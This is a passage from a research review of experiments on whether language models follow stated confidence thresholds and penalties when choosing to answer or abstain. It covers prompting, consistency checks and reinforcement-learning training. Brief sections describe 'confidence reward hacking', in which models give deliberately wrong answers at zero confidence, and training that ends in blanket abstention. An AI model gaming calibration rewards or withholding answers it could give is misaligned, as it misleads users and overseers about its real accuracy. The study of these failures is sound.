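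The table below shows the effect of each setting on GPT-4o, calculated from the same formula and its fitted parameters. The middle column gives the confidence at which GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain, which is in effect the threshold it applied. The last column gives its chance of abstaining on a question where its confidence was 80%.

| Stated threshold | Threshold in effect | Chance of abstaining at 80% confidence |
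|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54% | 18% |
| 20% | 65% | 30% |
| 50% | 82% | 53% |
| 80% | 99% | 75% |
| 90% | above 100% | 80% |

Raising the stated threshold raised the effective threshold, but by less than six points for every ten, and no setting brought the effective threshold below 54%. An operator could correct for this by stating 28% to get 70%. It is harder to correct for how gradually abstention responds to the stated threshold. At any given confidence, the stated threshold had to rise by 86 points, nearly its whole range, to move GPT-4o from a 20% chance of abstaining to an 80% chance.

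This calculation uses the confidence the researchers measured in Phase 1, but GPT-4o could have been comparing the threshold with a lower estimate of its own. The prompt asked the model not to report its own rating, so nobody knows what number, if any, it used. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the confidence the models stated in words predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for the measured confidence.

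Checking whether a model complies with a low threshold doesn't require a measure of its confidence. The most likely of four options must have at least a 25% chance of being right, so a compliant model never abstains at a threshold of 0%, 10% or 20%. But GPT-4o abstained on 47% of the questions at a threshold of 10%, as Moon notes in a summary of the experiment.

The other models erred in different ways, with scales of 1.49 for Qwen 80B, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. DeepSeek's scale is close to the ideal of 1, but a scale of 1 means only that confidence and threshold carry equal weight. A model with that scale could still abstain 40 points too early on every question.

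The prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write 20 paraphrases of the prompt. With 13 of them, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of the questions at a threshold of 100%. The researchers used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at that threshold. This paraphrase kept the private rating, the comparison and the oracle, but changed phrases such as "seek the advice of an oracle LLM" to "access an oracle LLM for help".

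Gemma's Phase 4 result therefore shows what the model can do with a prompt chosen for the purpose. An operator who wrote one sensible prompt without testing it might have got the flat line instead.

### Four frontier models on open questions

The 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues includes a case study of more capable models: Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In February 2026, the researchers gave them all of SimpleQA in its original open form, where the model has to produce the answer itself. They added a line stating a threshold of 0, 0.5, 0.75 or 0.9 and the matching credit for abstaining. At 0, the line told the model never to abstain. They also asked the questions without a scoring line. The models ran on default settings, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the companies.

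The table shows how the models behaved with no scoring line, and how their average score changed when the line stated a threshold of 0.5. Each error subtracted 1 point in both score columns. The shares of wrong and declined answers are calculated from the published scores and may be off by a percentage point because of rounding.

| Model | Right, no scoring line | Wrong | Declined | Score, no scoring line | Score, threshold of 0.5 stated |
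|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 0.07 | 0.14 |

Stating the threshold helped every model. Grok 4 gained the most. It went from giving about as many wrong answers as right ones to a lead of 22 points for right answers. Telling models never to abstain also worked. Claude Opus 4.5, which had declined a third of the questions, went from 37% right to 46%.

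Kalai and colleagues report that the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, in every case but one. But they did not abstain enough, so they scored below the always-abstain baseline at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. A score below that baseline means that the accuracy of the given answers is below the threshold. Someone who asked these models to answer only when more than 75% sure would have found more than a quarter of the answers wrong, and at 90%, more than a tenth. The calibrated model described earlier, whose confidence is evenly spread, would be wrong on 12.5% and 5% of its answers at those settings.

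Kalai and colleagues attribute the negative scores to overconfidence, and they may well be right, but the experiment can't distinguish overconfidence from a failure to apply the threshold. A model that is right 60% of the time might answer at a threshold of 0.9 because it believes it is 95% sure, which complies with the threshold, or it might correctly put its chance at 60% and answer anyway, which does not. It gets the same score either way. RiskEval recorded stated confidence, so it can tell the two problems apart to some extent, and it found both. The models were overconfident, and they also answered below the threshold that their own figures implied.

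The case study also tested a check in which the model answered each question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. With a stated threshold of 0.5, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 0.46 to 0.55 and GPT-5's from 0.18 to 0.30, with smaller gains for Grok 4 (0.22 to 0.26) and Claude Opus 4.5 (0.14 to 0.17). The check also helped at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9. So the models could produce useful evidence about their own errors that they had not used when they were given only the threshold.

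### Splitting the decision into steps

To follow a stated penalty, the model has to find an answer, estimate how likely that answer is to be right, and weigh the possible gain against the possible loss. In a short reply, it has to do all of this before it writes the first word.

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) reports an experiment in which frontier models answered multiple-choice questions, with prompts that stated the reward for a correct answer and the penalty for an error. According to Moon, the models refused more often as the penalty grew, but still did not always make the choices that would have earned the most points. They chose better when they only had to decide whether to answer or refuse, and when the task was split into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value.

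The paper reports experiments with two ways of splitting the task into three steps. One listed the steps in order in a single prompt. The other ran each step separately and fed its output into the next, so that the model used one skill at a time.

The gain from splitting suggests that the models fail partly because they have trouble combining the skills, not only because they lack them. This fits the consistency check, where a separate second look helped. It may also explain why the extra sentence in RiskEval had so little effect. The models were told to use their confidence, but they didn't have to settle on a figure before answering.

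Running the steps separately requires more calls to the model, which adds cost and delay for the operator. It also leaves little reason to use the model for the last step, because once the confidence is available as a number, ordinary software can compare it with the threshold without error.

### Why the results differ

The four experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Experiment | Questions | Number in the prompt | How the model abstains | Abstention as the number rises |
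|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Multiple choice and open | Penalty, 0.1 to 100 | Writes "ABSTAIN" | Almost flat |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Multiple choice | Threshold, 0% to 100% | Chooses option 5, to consult an oracle | Rises, but is too high at low thresholds |
| Kalai and colleagues | Open | Threshold and credit for abstaining, 0% to 90% | Declines in its own words | Rises, but is too low at high thresholds |
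| *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* | Multiple choice | Reward and penalty | Refuses | Rises, but departs from the best policy |

The type of question can't be the main explanation. Abstention rose on multiple-choice questions in two of the experiments and on open questions in another, while RiskEval used both types and found little change on either. Question type probably does affect how much models abstain overall. When abstaining is option 5 on a multiple-choice question, the model only has to write a digit, as it would to answer, whereas on an open question it has to write a refusal where it would normally write a fact.

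One difference that fits the results better is whether the prompt contains a percentage. RiskEval gave models only a penalty, so they had to convert a 10-point penalty into a 91% confidence threshold, while Kumaran and colleagues and Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold directly. Kalai and colleagues' small comparison of the two wordings doesn't test this conversion, because their example of a penalty wording also states the threshold. The conversion can't fully explain the results, because models in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* refused more as the penalty grew. The form of the incentive may also matter. Moon reports that in *I-CALM* (2026) a reward for abstaining affected abstention far more than a penalty for errors did.

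Abstentions also differ in what follows them. "I don't know" leaves the person without an answer, whereas Option 5 in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues lets the model consult an oracle that, according to the prompt, knows all the correct answers. If consulting it carries no penalty, abstaining is worth as much as being right. In the formula for the threshold with a cost of abstaining, *K* is then −*B*, so the threshold is (*C* + *B*)/(*B* + *C*) = 1. A model that treated the description as literally true and aimed only for a correct final answer would consult the oracle every time.

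This could account for some of GPT-4o's abstentions at a stated threshold of 10%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest instead that the model weights errors more heavily than unnecessary abstentions. Their data fit both explanations, and repeating the experiment with a plain "I don't know" as option 5 would help distinguish them. Either way, the result doesn't show that GPT-4o would be too cautious in a product where abstaining ends the conversation.

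Differences between models explain less of the variation in abstention than one might expect. GPT-5-mini kept answering in RiskEval whatever the penalty, but in the SimpleQA comparison with o4-mini, an instruction to always guess cut GPT-5-mini's abstention rate from 63% to 1.5%. At the top setting, a paraphrase of the prompt took Gemma 3 27B from hardly abstaining to abstaining on everything. Both cases suggest that whether abstention rises with the stated threshold or penalty depends on the prompt as well as the model.

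The four experiments tested models released between 2024 (GPT-4o) and late 2025, so the exact figures, such as GPT-4o's shift of −97.6, may be a poor guide to current models. An operator can still repeat the procedure on a newer model by asking it the same questions at several settings, then plotting coverage and accuracy against the number in the prompt.

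## Experiments that separate following a threshold from reacting to the wording

An instruction such as "abstain if you are less than 75% sure" gives the model both a threshold and permission to abstain. A model that reacts only to the permission will abstain more than it did without the instruction, which can look like following the threshold. In November 2026, Moon published experiments designed to distinguish following the threshold from reacting to the permission. In Moon's account, compliance requires that abstention be an available reply, that the model compare the threshold with a probability of being correct, and that this probability be a usable estimate. Naming the abstention reply meets only the first requirement but can increase abstention by itself.

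### Checks that need no confidence score

Nobody can observe the probability that a model acts on. Wang and colleagues used the confidence that models stated in words, but a model's decisions may depend on some other estimate. Moon's two consistency checks don't require knowing this probability. They assume only that the threshold in the prompt doesn't change how likely the model thinks its answer is to be right. If that holds, a model that follows the threshold may switch from answering to abstaining as the threshold rises, but never the reverse. The checks test whether coverage ever rises with the threshold, and whether any question declined at one threshold is answered at a higher one.

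Suppose an assistant declines the bridge question at a threshold of 0.5 and answers "1471" at 0.9. Declining implies a probability of at most 0.5 and answering implies one above 0.9, so the two decisions can't reflect the same belief. Checking each question is stricter than checking coverage. If an assistant drops ten answers and adds ten others when the threshold rises, its coverage stays the same, but the ten new answers are inconsistent with declining those questions at the lower threshold.

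An assistant passes both checks if it always answers or never answers. Moon therefore added a third check that gives the model the probability of being correct and tests whether the model compares that probability with the threshold.

### One added line against the threshold

Moon tested 12 checkpoints, or saved versions, of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts): OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. For each model, the checkpoints were one trained on example replies, one trained further on preferences between replies, and the released version. Half of the 1,000 short questions came from TriviaQA, a trivia collection, and half from PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure. Moon also tested eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, as an exploratory comparison.

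The prompts stated the threshold in Kalai and colleagues' 2026 wording. On 500 of the questions, Moon also tried adding the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the percentage of questions on which the models abstained, with and without that line.

| Model | No line, no threshold | No line, 0.5 | No line, 0.75 | No line, 0.9 | Line, no threshold | Line, 0.5 | Line, 0.75 | Line, 0.9 |
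|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |
| OLMo 3 7B, released | 12 | 80 | 70 | 68 | 58 | 97 | 97 | 98 |
| Tulu 3 8B, released | 2 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 23 | 82 | 76 | 78 |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 19 | 17 | 19 | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 6 | 17 | 16 | 14 | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6 | 40 | 36 | 37 | 90 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With the line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without the line, the same increase lowered it by 5.5 points, so the checkpoints failed the coverage check on average. Adding the rule at a threshold of 0.5 had raised abstention from 4% to 24%, so the models reacted to the presence of a rule but hardly at all to the number in it.

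Abstention was already at 93% and had little room to rise, but it also failed to rise without the line, when it had plenty of room. Four of the eight exploratory models abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions even with the line, and raising the threshold added at most 3.4 points.

The question-by-question check used five thresholds from 0.5 to 0.99 and left out the extra line. On average, 13.5% of a checkpoint's questions received inconsistent decisions. The share was 40.1% for the released OLMo 3 and only 1.4% for one OLMo 2 checkpoint, but that checkpoint answered nearly everything, which left little room for inconsistency. Moon had turned off random sampling, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the inconsistent decisions. The experiment can't rule out that the threshold changed the model's confidence in its answer. A setting that worked this way would serve users poorly,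 though, because raising the threshold would make the model more confident.

Decisions were much more consistent with the line in place, and a model that rated nearly every answer below 50% would comply by abstaining on almost every question. To be complying, the released OLMo 3 would have to rate its answers to 483 of the 500 questions below 50%. That would not be absurd, since 32% of those answers were right. But when Moon asked this checkpoint for its confidence directly, it gave 90% or more for 93% of its answers.

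Other wording changes also affected abstention more than the threshold did. At 0.75, without the "I abstain" line, two paraphrases of the rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%. A request to keep replies short produced 9%, and permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold, produced 55%. The "I abstain" line both names a reply and restricts the format. Since asking for brevity lowered abstention and giving permission raised it, naming the reply probably made the difference.

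### Supplying the probability

For the third check, Moon showed the model a question, its own earlier answer, the threshold rule and a statement such as "The probability that the candidate answer is correct is 70%." The model had to choose between two letters, one for giving the answer and one for abstaining. The check used 50 questions and seven stated probabilities.

When the stated probability is 60%, 70%, 80% or 85%, a model following the rule should answer at a threshold of 0.5 and abstain at 0.9. When it is 20%, 40% or 95%, the right decision is the same at both thresholds. Moon measured how much the chance of answering fell between the two thresholds in the first group, then subtracted the fall in the second group to remove any general caution caused by a bigger number. A model scores 1 if it follows the rule exactly and 0 if it ignores the threshold, and the 12 checkpoints averaged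 0.037.

That score heavily penalizes models whose decisions change gradually. A model as gradual as the released OLMo 3 would score only about 0.2 even if it switched between abstaining and answering at the correct thresholds. OLMo 3 scored 0.093. With thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at stated probabilities of 55%, 64% and 68%, respectively, so its switching point moved in the right direction but much too little. For Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, the model's own P(True) score affected decisions about as much as the supplied probability did, which makes their low scores on this test harder to interpret.

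The models did better when the prompt described a quiz and a candidate answer without including an actual question. The average score rose to 0.182, and the Tulu 3 checkpoints reached 0.30 to 0.51, compared with 0.03 to 0.05 when a question was present. Some models could partly apply the rule to bare numbers but not to an answer of their own. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 even with real questions, yet it was among the models whose abstention barely changed in the main experiment, so being able to compare two numbers doesn't ensure that a model will do so when it answers.

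Moon also examined whether the models declined the right questions. Without the extra line, their abstentions included 6.8 more correct answers per 100 than if software had withheld the same number of answers, starting with those with the lowest P(True). This result is fragile, since it ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints and changed with the grading method.

### Training the decision or moving it outside

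Moon then trained the released OLMo 3 on 2,276 TriviaQA questions to apply the threshold itself. The model was trained to answer if its P(True), recalibrated against graded answers, exceeded the stated threshold, and to say "I don't know" otherwise. Training prompts either set a threshold of 0.5 or 0.9 or required an answer every time. The trained model answered 31% of test questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and its score was indistinguishable from the always-abstain baseline.

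A second version, trained on four thresholds, came much closer. It answered 64% of questions at 0.3, 54% at 0.4, 27% at 0.5, 19% at 0.6 and 5% at 0.75, although it had not been trained on 0.4, 0.6 or 0.75. It decided inconsistently on only 0.1% of questions. It still failed a test that Moon had fixed before the run. To pass, its decisions at each new threshold had to match the training rule for that threshold better than the rule for a neighbouring one. Moon notes that a model can comply with the thresholds without meeting this requirement.

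Adding "Keep your reply to a few words." before the question caused a more worrying failure. It raised this version's coverage at a threshold of 0.75 from about 5% to 93%. An operator who tested only the training wording would have found that the threshold worked, then made it stop working by asking for shorter replies.

The negative results come from one training recipe on one main model. When Moon repeated the two-threshold training on Qwen2.5-7B, the model scored 0.088 points per question above the always-abstain baseline (on the 2025 scale) at a threshold of 0.75, which was not used in training.

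Moon also tried an external threshold, which *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) tests too. The confidence score was the model's recalibrated P(True). Raising the threshold can't increase coverage here, because the scores stay the same while the cut-off rises. The table compares the external threshold with the "I abstain" line, averaged over the 12 checkpoints.

| Threshold | Coverage, "I abstain" line | Coverage, external threshold | Accuracy, "I abstain" line | Accuracy, external threshold |
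|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 46% | 82% | 71% |
| 0.75 | 9% | 17% | 84% | 82% |
| 0.9 | 8% | 4% | 81% | 89% |

The external threshold did clearly better at 0.5, scoring 0.067 points more per question on the 2026 scale, mostly because it allowed many more answers. At 0.75 the difference was too small to distinguish from zero, and at 0.9 it was only 0.006 points. These figures are somewhat biased towards the external threshold because Moon recalibrated the scores using other questions from the same test set.

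Recalibrating on a different question set gave much worse results. With scores recalibrated on TriviaQA and applied to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the software released 29% of the answers and scored 0.066 points below the always-abstain baseline. Those figures imply that only about 52% of the released answers were right, although the setting was supposed to require 75% confidence in each. In the opposite direction, from PopQA to TriviaQA, the threshold was too cautious but still beat the always-abstain baseline at 0.5. Recalibrating on the wrong questions misplaces the threshold, and the operator won't see the mistake without grading some answers from the new source.

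### How much weight the results can bear

The models are small, and larger ones may behave differently. Moon's four released models did not abstain detectably more at a threshold of 0.9 than at 0.75 on a set of SimpleQA questions, whereas the frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested generally abstained more as the threshold rose. In three model families, the larger version also responded more in the probe. The small models' flat line is therefore weak evidence about frontier assistants. The size of the wording effect is a better reason for concern, because it shows how easily an evaluator could mistake a reaction to the wording for following the threshold.

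Moon worked alone, and the record of the analysis plan rests largely on Moon's own word. Moon fixed the main hypotheses before the main run and kept digital fingerprints of the files, but the only outside timestamp dates from just before grading, when the probe's outputs already existed. Moon designed both the comparison with the external threshold and the four-threshold training after seeing earlier results. These limitations could not plausibly produce a gap as large as the one between 71 points and −0.8.

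The inconsistency figures depend more on how replies are graded. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted evasive replies as abstentions even if they never said "I don't know". A simpler rule that checked the first sentence for such phrases found inconsistent decisions on 32% to 54% of questions for the OLMo 3 checkpoints, but on at most 2.3% for the others. The main grader's figures are more reliable because it agreed with hand-checked labels on 97% of a random sample, compared with 84% for the simpler rule.

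### How prompts offer the choice to abstain

Newer commercial models are sensitive to wording too. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite on logic problems whose correct answer was always "true" or "false". When "Unknown" was added as an option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and accuracy fell by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", had almost the same effect. In one reply, the model wrote that it was using "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. Adding "Unknown" to four-option questions changed little. Larger models in the Gemma family were less affected than smaller ones.

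Ling and colleagues conclude that such abstentions are a bias, because the models got about 66% of the declined problems right when they could no longer abstain. This shows that offering the option to abstain changes behaviour, but not that every abstention was a mistake. The models got about 79% of all the problems right, so the ones they declined were harder than average. The prompt stated no threshold, and at a threshold of 0.75, a model should withhold an answer that has a 66% chance of being right.

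Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, removed the correct option from 1,118 multiple-choice mathematics questions, so the only good reply was to abstain. They measured how often models still chose an option on questions they had reliably solved before. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was 13.1%, 12.8% and 13.2% with penalties of 0.5, 1 and 2 points for a wrong choice. With the penalty fixed at 1, the rate was 23.5% when the instruction mentioned only the scoring and 12.8% when it warned that there might be no valid option. For Gemini 3.0 Flash, the warning cut the rate from 31.2% to 9.1%. The similar rates across penalties are only weak evidence that GPT-5-mini ignores the penalty, since a model that sees that every option is wrong should abstain at any penalty. But the warning clearly changed how both models responded to questions they could solve.

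### Rewards, penalties and principles

*I-CALM* (April 2026) tests prompts that ask a model for a confidence figure and state the payoffs for its responses. Its main tests used GPT-5 mini, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and Llama-3-8B on the 14,267 questions of PopQA. Scheme A gave 1 point for a correct answer and deducted 1 for an error. Scheme B added a reward for "I don't know", usually 0.4 points. The full method also included five principles, telling the model to be truthful, show respect and humility, assume nothing without evidence, take responsibility for its words, and honour reason and clarity. Whenever a model abstained, it had to give its best guess so the researchers could check what it had withheld.

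For GPT-5 mini, coverage fell from 85% under Scheme A to 69% under Scheme B and 56% with the principles. The error rate among its answers fell from 49% to 42% and then to 36%. These changes alone don't show that the model followed the threshold implied by the payoffs. A correct answer earns 1 point, an error loses 1 and abstaining earns *r*, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the probability of being correct exceeds (1 + *r*)/2. The table compares that threshold with what GPT-5 mini did.

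| Reward for abstaining | Implied threshold | Coverage, payoffs only | Accuracy, payoffs only | Coverage, with principles | Accuracy, with principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 0.5 | 84.8% | 51.4% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 68.8% | 58.4% | 58.9% | 63.3% |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 68.9% | 58.2% | 56.4% | 64.5% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | 68.2% | 58.2% | 59.1% | 62.4% |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 64.8% | 60.0% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

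Mentioning a reward of 0.2 for abstaining cut coverage by 16 points, and raising the reward to 0.8 cut it by another four. With the principles in place, coverage rose by four points as the implied threshold went from 0.7 to 0.9, which fails Moon's first check. Moon takes these figures to mean that whether the prompt rewards abstention matters more than the size of the reward.

*I-CALM* tested more extreme payoffs and found that the reward for abstaining matters more than the penalty for errors. Raising Scheme B's penalty from 1 to 100 left coverage at 69%, although the implied threshold rose to over 99%. Raising its reward from 0.4 to 40 reduced coverage to about 43%, judging by the published error rates. This supports the finding, but neither the penalty nor the reward worked as a threshold. A model that maximised its points would have answered nothing when abstaining earned 40 points and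 a correct answer earned 1.

Removing the request for a confidence figure had an even larger effect, cutting the full method's coverage from 56% to 25% and making the model withhold many more correct answers. A plain instruction to say "I don't know" when the model truly didn't know, with no payoffs or confidence request, had very different effects across models. GPT-5 mini answered 29% of questions, Gemini 70% and Llama-3-8B 0.2%.

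The principles may improve the choice of which questions to decline, but the evidence is mixed. The researchers compared the full method with software that ranked answers by the model's stated confidence, with both answering the same share of questions. They measured the share of wrong answers withheld minus the share of correct answers withheld. The reported average improvement of 28.7% combines gains of 78% for Llama-3-8B and 16% for Gemini with a loss of 8% for GPT-5 mini. The GPT-5 mini results, which come from its minimal reasoning setting, also lie close to a single curve of error rate against abstention across all the payoffs and prompts. Changing the wording mostly moved that model along the curve, in steps that an operator would have to find by trial.

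### Checks on a deployed assistant

An operator can run most of these tests through an ordinary text interface, using the product's real instructions and a few hundred typical questions with known answers:

1. Ask every question at several thresholds and check that coverage never rises with the threshold.
2. Count the questions that the assistant declines at one threshold and answers at a higher one. Repeat one setting first to measure random variation. When Moon turned on random sampling and asked the released OLMo 3 each of 100 questions five times at 0.75, it made the same decision all five times on only 45.
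3. Keep the threshold fixed and change something unrelated, such as the requested length of the reply. Coverage should stay about the same.
4. Ask the declined questions again with an instruction to answer regardless. These answers should be wrong more often than the ones the assistant gave freely. The accuracy of the freely given answers should also be above the threshold.
5. Supply a probability for a proposed answer and ask whether to give it or abstain. The decision should flip near the stated threshold.

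The operator also needs a reliable way to count abstentions. In Moon's study, at a threshold of 0.75 without the "I abstain" line, 12.7% of the replies were abstentions stated in the first sentence, and another 7.7% were abstentions not stated there. A search for "I don't know" would have counted many of the second group as answers.

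## Experiments in training models to obey a threshold

The experiments so far mostly tested models as released. A developer could instead use reinforcement learning to teach a model to follow a threshold. The model writes many replies, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. In threshold-conditioned training, each prompt states a threshold *t*, which varies from prompt to prompt, and the software scores replies by Kalai and colleagues' 2025 rule, which deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. If this works, a single model can follow whatever threshold a user types.

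In theory, this reward teaches a model to obey the threshold, because answering raises the expected reward only when the probability of being correct exceeds *t*. The bridge date, with its 60% chance of being right, is worth giving at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9, so a model can score best at both only by using the number in the prompt. But training can stop well short of the best policy, because a model that ignores *t* may still score fairly well with a single level of caution that suits the average penalty.

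### A threshold in the training prompt

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used mathematics problems to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, to obey a threshold. They drew *t* uniformly from 0 to 1 and stated it in the wording of Kalai and colleagues (2025). During the 60 training steps, they tested the model on AIME 2024, a competition for American school students. The abstention rate hardly changed with *t*. At a threshold of 0, where the model should always answer, it declined so often that it tended to solve fewer problems than a model with ordinary training. At 1, where it should have answered only if certain, it still gave wrong answers.

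Moon cites this paper as finding that decisions are insensitive to *t*, which is accurate for this variant. Wu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and blame the noise that random thresholds add to training. The choice of thresholds may also have encouraged the model to abstain too much. The penalty grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, and its average is infinite when *t* is spread evenly up to 1. A model that ignores *t* then does best by declining every problem it might get wrong.

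Wu and colleagues' other variants take *t* out of the prompt. In the main one, the model answers every problem and states a confidence *c*, and software withholds the answer if *c* is below *t*. The reward is the payoff averaged over all thresholds and rescaled to stay between −1 and 1, which gives 2*c* − *c*² for a correct answer and −*c*² for a wrong one. If the answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected reward is 2*pc* − *c*², which is highest when *c* equals *p*. A model that reports *c* = *p* has an expected reward of *p*², so it can also increase its reward by getting more answers right.

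A reward for calibration alone can encourage a model to give wrong answers on purpose. Suppose the model loses points equal to the squared gap between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If an answer has a 40% chance of being right and the model reports 40% confidence, it loses 0.24 points on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence loses nothing. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) observed this in training and call it "confidence reward hacking" in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. They also proved that averaging the threshold payoff across thresholds prevents it, as long as every threshold gets some weight.

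Another variant takes the confidence score from the critic, a second network that some reinforcement learning methods train to predict the reward. The table gives results on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems.

| Model | Problems solved | AUROC of confidence | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 36% | 0.79 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to state its confidence | 40% | 0.90 | 0.18 |
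| Qwen3-4B, critic's score | 39% | 0.88 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68% | 0.71 | 0.16 |

Training therefore improved the confidence score, especially its calibration, without reducing accuracy. With these variants, the model is not given the user's threshold *t*, and the system's decisions change with *t* only because software compares the confidence score to it.

Some of the improvement carried over to SimpleQA, although the model had trained only on mathematics. Its AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.70 and its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46. Wu and colleagues describe that error as on par with Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4, but it is close only to Gemini's 0.45, since Grok's was 0.31. They also trained the model to rate each step of a solution, so that an interface could highlight the doubtful ones. That would suit the biography with dozens of claims better than withholding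 the whole text.

### Models trained for one penalty each

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, began by testing whether a warning in the prompt was enough to make models abstain when unsure. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, questions from GSM8K, GPQA and the medical exam set MedQA. The prompts stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points per error and told the models to maximise their expected reward. On GSM8K, the models almost never abstained at any penalty. In one reply, DeepSeek-V3 mentioned the 5-point penalty, drafted "I don't know" as the safest answer, and then gave a wrong number. On MedQA, the models never abstained, although 6% to 36% of their answers were wrong.

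They conclude that prompts cannot override a trained habit of answering. Their GPQA results don't fully support this, since GPT-4o's abstention rate rose from 5% with no penalty to 21% with a 100-point penalty, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 2% to 11%. The MedQA result is also surprising. If it is correct, none of about 70,000 replies chose "I don't know", even though the same format produced abstentions on GPQA, so a counting error is worth ruling out.

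Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, keeps the penalty fixed throughout training, so each penalty produces a separate model. They first trained Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth. The model trained without a penalty answered everything and got 84% right. The model trained with a penalty of 10 declined about a third of the puzzles and got over 99% of the rest right. They then trained Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems.

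| Penalty in training | Implied threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 11.4% | 0.1% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 6.1% | 8.2% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 5.2% | 13.0% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

The models mostly declined the right problems. On the problems that the penalty-1 model usually declined, the no-penalty model was correct only 34% of the time, compared with 88% overall. On those that the penalty-10 model usually declined, the no-penalty model was correct 75% of the time. At a penalty of 10, declining a set of problems is still better than answering them with 75% accuracy.

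In an experiment on medical questions, raising the penalty stated in the prompt from 1 to 5 changed Qwen3-1.7B's abstention rate only from 6.6% to 5.9% before any penalty training. Separate copies trained at those penalties abstained on 46% and 93% of the questions, and their remaining answers were 59% and 87% correct, above the implied thresholds of 50% and 83%. The same held on MedQA, which neither copy had trained on. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also fixes the payoffs before training, including the reward for abstaining, so a new setting requires a new model.

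### One model trained on all the penalties

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained a single MATH model on all five penalties, stating in each prompt which one applied. Its abstention rate rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest, compared with 34 points across the separate models. A model trained at a constant penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better overall. The adjustable model had learned to apply roughly the same compromise threshold, about 78%, whatever penalty the prompt stated.

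The scores for the separate models suggest why. Using the penalty-2 model for all five penalties would score an average of 0.654 points per problem, and switching to the matching model each time would raise that only to 0.682. A model that ignored the penalty could therefore earn nearly all of the available reward, so training added little reward for learning to adjust to it. Harder questions would increase that reward. In the even-spread example, where half of the answers are wrong, adjusting to these five penalties would nearly double the average score, from 0.11 to 0.21. But hard questions also increase the risk that the model stops answering entirely.

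### How training can end in constant abstention

When trained with a penalty of 20, the puzzle model ended up declining every puzzle. It could have scored higher by answering some, since the model trained with a penalty of 10 would have averaged 0.56 points per puzzle at a penalty of 20. The penalty-10 model also came close to declining everything. It declined 97% of the easy puzzles around step 80, but only 10% by step 300.

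Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain how a model can get stuck. Let *a* be the probability that it answers a question, *v* the log-odds of answering, and *m* the average score from answering. Developers often add an anchor of strength β, which pulls the model back towards its original log-odds, *v*₀. Training then changes *v* in proportion to

*a*(1 − *a*) × [*m* − β(*v* − *v*₀)].

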